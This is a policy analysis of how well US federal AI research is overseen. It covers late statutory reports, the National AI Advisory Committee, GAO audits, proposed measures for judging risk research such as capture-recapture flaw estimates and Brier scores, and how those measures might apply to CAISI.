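| Strategic plan with metrics | January 1, 2023, then at least every three years | The statute names nobody | Almost five months late; update overdue since May 2026 |
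| Advisory committee's report | January 1, 2022, then at least every three years | The president and ten congressional committees | First one more than a year late |
| Merit review of an AI institute | When the institute applies for another five years | The agency that funds it | No duty to publish |

The review of the institutes is the least visible of these checks. Under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, the funding agency judges each renewal application by its own criteria, and Congress did not require an outside evaluation. TRAILS, the institute for trustworthy AI, could therefore win a second award without the public learning what the first one achieved.

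The Act also called for a National Academies study of how AI affects the workforce, rather than a review of federal research. The Academies published it in November 2024, almost four years after the Act became law.

### The annual report for fiscal year 2026

President Trump sent Congress his budget for fiscal year 2026 on May 2, 2025, so the yearly report was due on July 31. The National Science and Technology Council published it in May 2026. By then Congress had passed the 2026 appropriations act for NIST, NSF and DOE, and the president had requested a budget for 2027. The committees received the breakdown of the 2026 request too late to use it in deciding that year's funding.

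The previous edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), was also late but contained more.

| Content | Fiscal year 2025 edition | Fiscal year 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by agency and subject | Yes | Yes |
| Spending on the AI institutes by agency | Yes | No |
| Description of each institute | Yes, in an appendix | No, only a web address |
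| Work of the groups that coordinate agencies | Yes | No |

The council states at the front of the 2026 edition that the document serves as the report on progress with the institutes. The document discusses the institutes in only one sentence, where the council calls them important investments and directs readers to an NSF website.

The linked website can be more current than the supplement. For example, AI Institutes' *NSF Invests $100M in 5 National AI Research Institutes and NSF AIVO* covers the awards of July 2025, which the supplement leaves out. But the statute calls for a report "that includes" a description of the institutes, and a web address is not a description. NSF can also change or remove the page at any time, which would leave the committees with no fixed record of what it contained in a given year.

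The older appendix, the National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024), meets the duty much better. It gives the aims, partners and launch year of all 25 institutes, but yearly dollar amounts for only the five that the Department of Agriculture funds. Readers have to look up the grants for the other 20 in NSF's database.

The appendix is also written mostly in the future tense. For example, an institute at the University of Oklahoma, launched in 2020, "will work to improve" the accuracy and reliability of AI weather models, although it was by then about four years into a five-year award. A committee could learn the institute's purpose from this, but not whether its methods worked.

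The report for fiscal year 2027 was due by the end of July 2026. No public edition appears to have come out by early December.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

The Act created the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) to advise the president and the White House office that coordinates the Initiative. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* lists 13 subjects on which the committee is to advise. Three could amount to an audit of risk research: whether the Initiative has met its goals according to the metrics in the strategic plan, whether the balance of funding is right, and whether the Initiative adequately addresses safety, security and ethics.

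The committee's first report was due on January 1, 2022, but the commerce secretary did not appoint the first members until that spring. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* announced the appointments. The report came out in 2023 and, according to NAIAC (2024), proposed 14 objectives and 24 actions for the White House.

Much of the committee's later work was also policy advice. Its archive lists recommendations on government purchasing, institutions to support safer AI, and applying NIST's risk framework in a way that respects people's rights (NAIAC, 2025). Such advice doesn't assess what the government's research has achieved, and no review of the Initiative against the plan's metrics appears to be public.

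NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists a Google executive as vice chair and a co-founder of Anthropic as a member, alongside people from universities, labor and civil society. Company members bring to the review knowledge of how developers build and test models, but they also work for firms whose products federal researchers test. NIST, one of the agencies under review, provides the committee's staff support.

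On January 28, 2025, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) approved a report for the new Trump administration with recommendations in ten areas, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). In the draft, NAIAC (2025) offered to meet officials and hear their priorities.

The committee still exists in law because Congress exempted it from the usual rule that federal advisory committees end after two years unless the government renews them. On July 22, 2026, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page listed no upcoming meetings, offered the names of current members by email, and still invited nominations. Members serve three-year terms, according to a later Commerce Department announcement, so the first members' terms would have ended in 2025 unless the secretary reappointed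 them.

This inactivity may not yet violate the statute, which requires a report every three years but sets no minimum number of meetings. The committee reported in May 2024, so its next report is due by May 2027. The delay in the strategic plan makes that report harder to write, because the committee is supposed to judge progress by the plan's metrics.

### The progress report for 2020 to 2024

The government's broadest account of its AI research is the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024). The council arranged it by the nine strategies of the 2023 plan, then by agency. The agency staff who ran or funded the work wrote the report themselves.

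A table near the start marks which of 21 agencies contributed to each strategy. Eleven are marked for safety and security, and 18 for long-term research. A mark means "some level of effort", so an agency that held one workshop would get the same mark as an agency that spent $50 million.

The text has more detail and sometimes includes a result. For instance, the Census Bureau tested software that compares satellite images to find new or demolished housing, and the software found changes in a fraction of the time staff had needed. That entry is evidence of progress in using AI, but it gives no error rate, so a reader cannot tell how many houses the software missed.

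The council would have needed a baseline to evaluate the safety strategy in the same way. For example, it could have measured how many of a standard set of attacks on image-recognition software succeeded in 2020 and repeated the test in 2024. It would also have had to report failed projects and compare agency-funded defenses with those companies developed on their own. Instead, it chose examples and presented the growth in spending as a sign of commitment.

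The council acknowledged that its report left out classified projects and some smaller ones. The report is a good directory of programs, but it only weakly supports the council's conclusion that agencies had mounted a "comprehensive response" to the plan, because nearly any collection of relevant projects would fit that description.

### GAO, the inspector general and the National Academies

GAO can audit agencies without a special instruction from Congress. Its largest relevant review, in December 2023, covered the government's own use of AI. GAO compared the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies with federal guidance and checked whether the agencies had carried out selected legal requirements. The review excluded the Defense Department, which GAO had covered separately.

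Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI. Only five gave complete information for every use, and two listed systems that were not AI. Ten agencies had met all the requirements specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. The Commerce Department had completed a required plan for AI standards. OSTP had failed to tell agencies which of them had to follow a memo on regulating AI.

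GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Ten agencies agreed with theirs, three partly agreed, and four took no position. OSTP disagreed, and OMB accepted one recommendation and rejected another. By July 2025, only three agencies had acted, completing four recommendations between them. Commerce and DOE had agreed to correct their inventories but were not among the three.

Even four is a generous count. One of the four recommendations was for OMB to publish a schedule for its AI policies. GAO closed it in July 2024 because President Biden's Executive Order 14110 contained such a schedule, but President Trump revoked that order six months later.

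A second GAO review, in September 2025, covered a wider range of duties but did not judge whether agencies had met them. GAO searched five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents and found 94 current AI requirements that applied to or affected the whole government. They included NIST's work on standards and NSF's AI institutes. OMB and OSTP declined to meet the auditors, though OSTP sent written comments. Because OSTP leads the interagency committee, GAO could not question the officials who know most about the late reports.

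An agency can also miss a reporting duty for years with little consequence. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024 and released its first in March 2026.

**NIST's capacity.** The Commerce Department's inspector general has audited how NIST manages one large task, the National Vulnerability Database, but not its AI research. *Commerce OIG Calls for Changes to NIST Vulnerability Database Management* (Smith, 2026) reports that the audit found a growing backlog and gaps in planning, processing and coordination. NIST responded that it was making reforms. The AI flaw bill, H.R. 9333, would let NIST adapt an existing database to hold reports of AI flaws. If NIST chose this one, it would add a new and less well-defined kind of flaw to a system that is already behind.

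The Commerce Department inspector general's list of NIST reviews, *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, includes a May 2024 report that found NIST had exceeded its hiring goals for the semiconductor program but had no comprehensive workforce plan. This suggests that NIST can hire quickly when Congress provides enough money, which the AI center has not had. In 2023, a National Academies committee found that NIST's deteriorating buildings were harming its research.

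None of these reviews examined whether federal research on AI risk produced anything useful, and no other GAO or inspector general audit appears to have done so.

### Why risk research is hard to evaluate

Nobody can observe what would have happened in the United States without a given piece of AI safety research, so its effect can't be measured the way a drug trial measures a drug's, by comparing patients who took it with patients who did not. The problem is worst for rare disasters, which will probably not happen with or without the research.

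Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a certain disaster from 2% to 1%. The chance of five years without a disaster is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90 without the safeguard, and 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95 with it

Five years without an incident are only about 1.05 times as likely if a safeguard halves the risk as if it does nothing. An agency that cited those years as proof of success would therefore have almost no evidence, even if the safeguard had worked.

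Results also arrive late. IARPA's program on hidden backdoors produced its final report seven years after it launched. Congress sets the next year's funding long before it can know what such projects achieved.

Agencies tend to report what they can count immediately, such as grants, workshops and papers. But papers vary widely in importance. If NSF rewarded grantees for the number of papers they published, a team could split one study of chatbot failures into four and look four times as productive. Such a reward would give the team no reason to spend a year checking whether an earlier result was right.

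Credit is also hard to assign, because a developer that fixes a flaw after a federal test might have found it a week later without the test.

### Measures that could work

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by measuring steps between the research and the harm. In May 2026, GAO published a method for assessing how competitive countries are in AI, and it would also suit risk research. Analysts choose an outcome, select indicators for it, analyze the data and develop policy options. For risk research, an outcome might be that developers find dangerous flaws in a model before releasing it to the public.

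| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Developers that use a federal test when deciding whether to release a model | They may adopt only easy tests |
| Flaws found before release | Serious flaws that the developer confirms and fixes | A careful developer leaves few to find |
| Replication | Findings that an independent team reproduces | A test can give the same wrong answer twice |
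| Use in standards | Standards or purchasing rules that rely on the research | Writing a standard can take years |
| Forecasts | Predictions that later events confirm | Forecasters may choose safe questions |

The number of flaws found has an obvious weakness, since it leaves out those that everyone missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their solution can be adapted. Two teams test the same model without sharing their findings. If one finds *n*₁ flaws, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is

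*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If a federal team finds 20 flaws, the developer finds 30 and 12 are the same, the estimated total is 50 (20 × 30 ÷ 12). Together they found 38, so about 12 remain undiscovered. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Both teams will probably find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate is still better than treating 38 as the total.

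Forecasts can be scored too. If a researcher gives an event a probability *p*, the Brier score is (*p* − 1)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Always guessing 50% scores 0.25, so a researcher's average over many forecasts shows whether they do better than that.

Agencies would have to choose the measures before seeing the results. Otherwise, an agency whose program had produced many papers but no adopted tests could choose to judge the program by its papers.

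### Applying the measures to CAISI

CAISI is a good program to try this on because it has a clear subject and has published some of its work. In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce gave it tasks such as evaluating models and representing American interests abroad, but set no targets for results. NIST (2026) divides CAISI's testing into general capabilities, such as mathematics and software engineering, and dangerous capabilities in cyber, chemical and biological domains. The measures apply mainly to the dangerous capabilities.

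**Adoption.** Five American developers have agreements that give the center access. The agreements don't show that the developers use its tests when deciding whether to release a model, and there is no public figure for how many do.

OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the center had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. This is the strongest public evidence that the center's work has made a product safer, but it is only one case, and there is no yearly total to compare it with.

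**Replication.** The center reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. Outsiders can repeat the center's public tests of DeepSeek's models but not its private ones.

**Use in standards.** The center's guidance on uplift studies is still a draft, so it is too early to judge it. A fair test would be whether companies and other agencies use the final version to design their own studies.

The center has not published any forecasts that outsiders could score for accuracy, though it could base one on its estimate of how far Chinese models lag.

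The center could fill most of these gaps by publishing one page a year that lists how many models it tested before release, how many serious flaws developers confirmed and how many they fixed. It could leave out company names, although with only five developers, readers might sometimes guess which one had the most flaws. Auditors with security clearances could check the totals for classified tests.

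Congress could require such a page if it renews the National AI Initiative Act. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) describes a January hearing as preparation for that renewal. A Senate bill from February (U.S. Congress, 2026) includes a progress report and a GAO study, but places the study under a heading on regulatory barriers to innovation.
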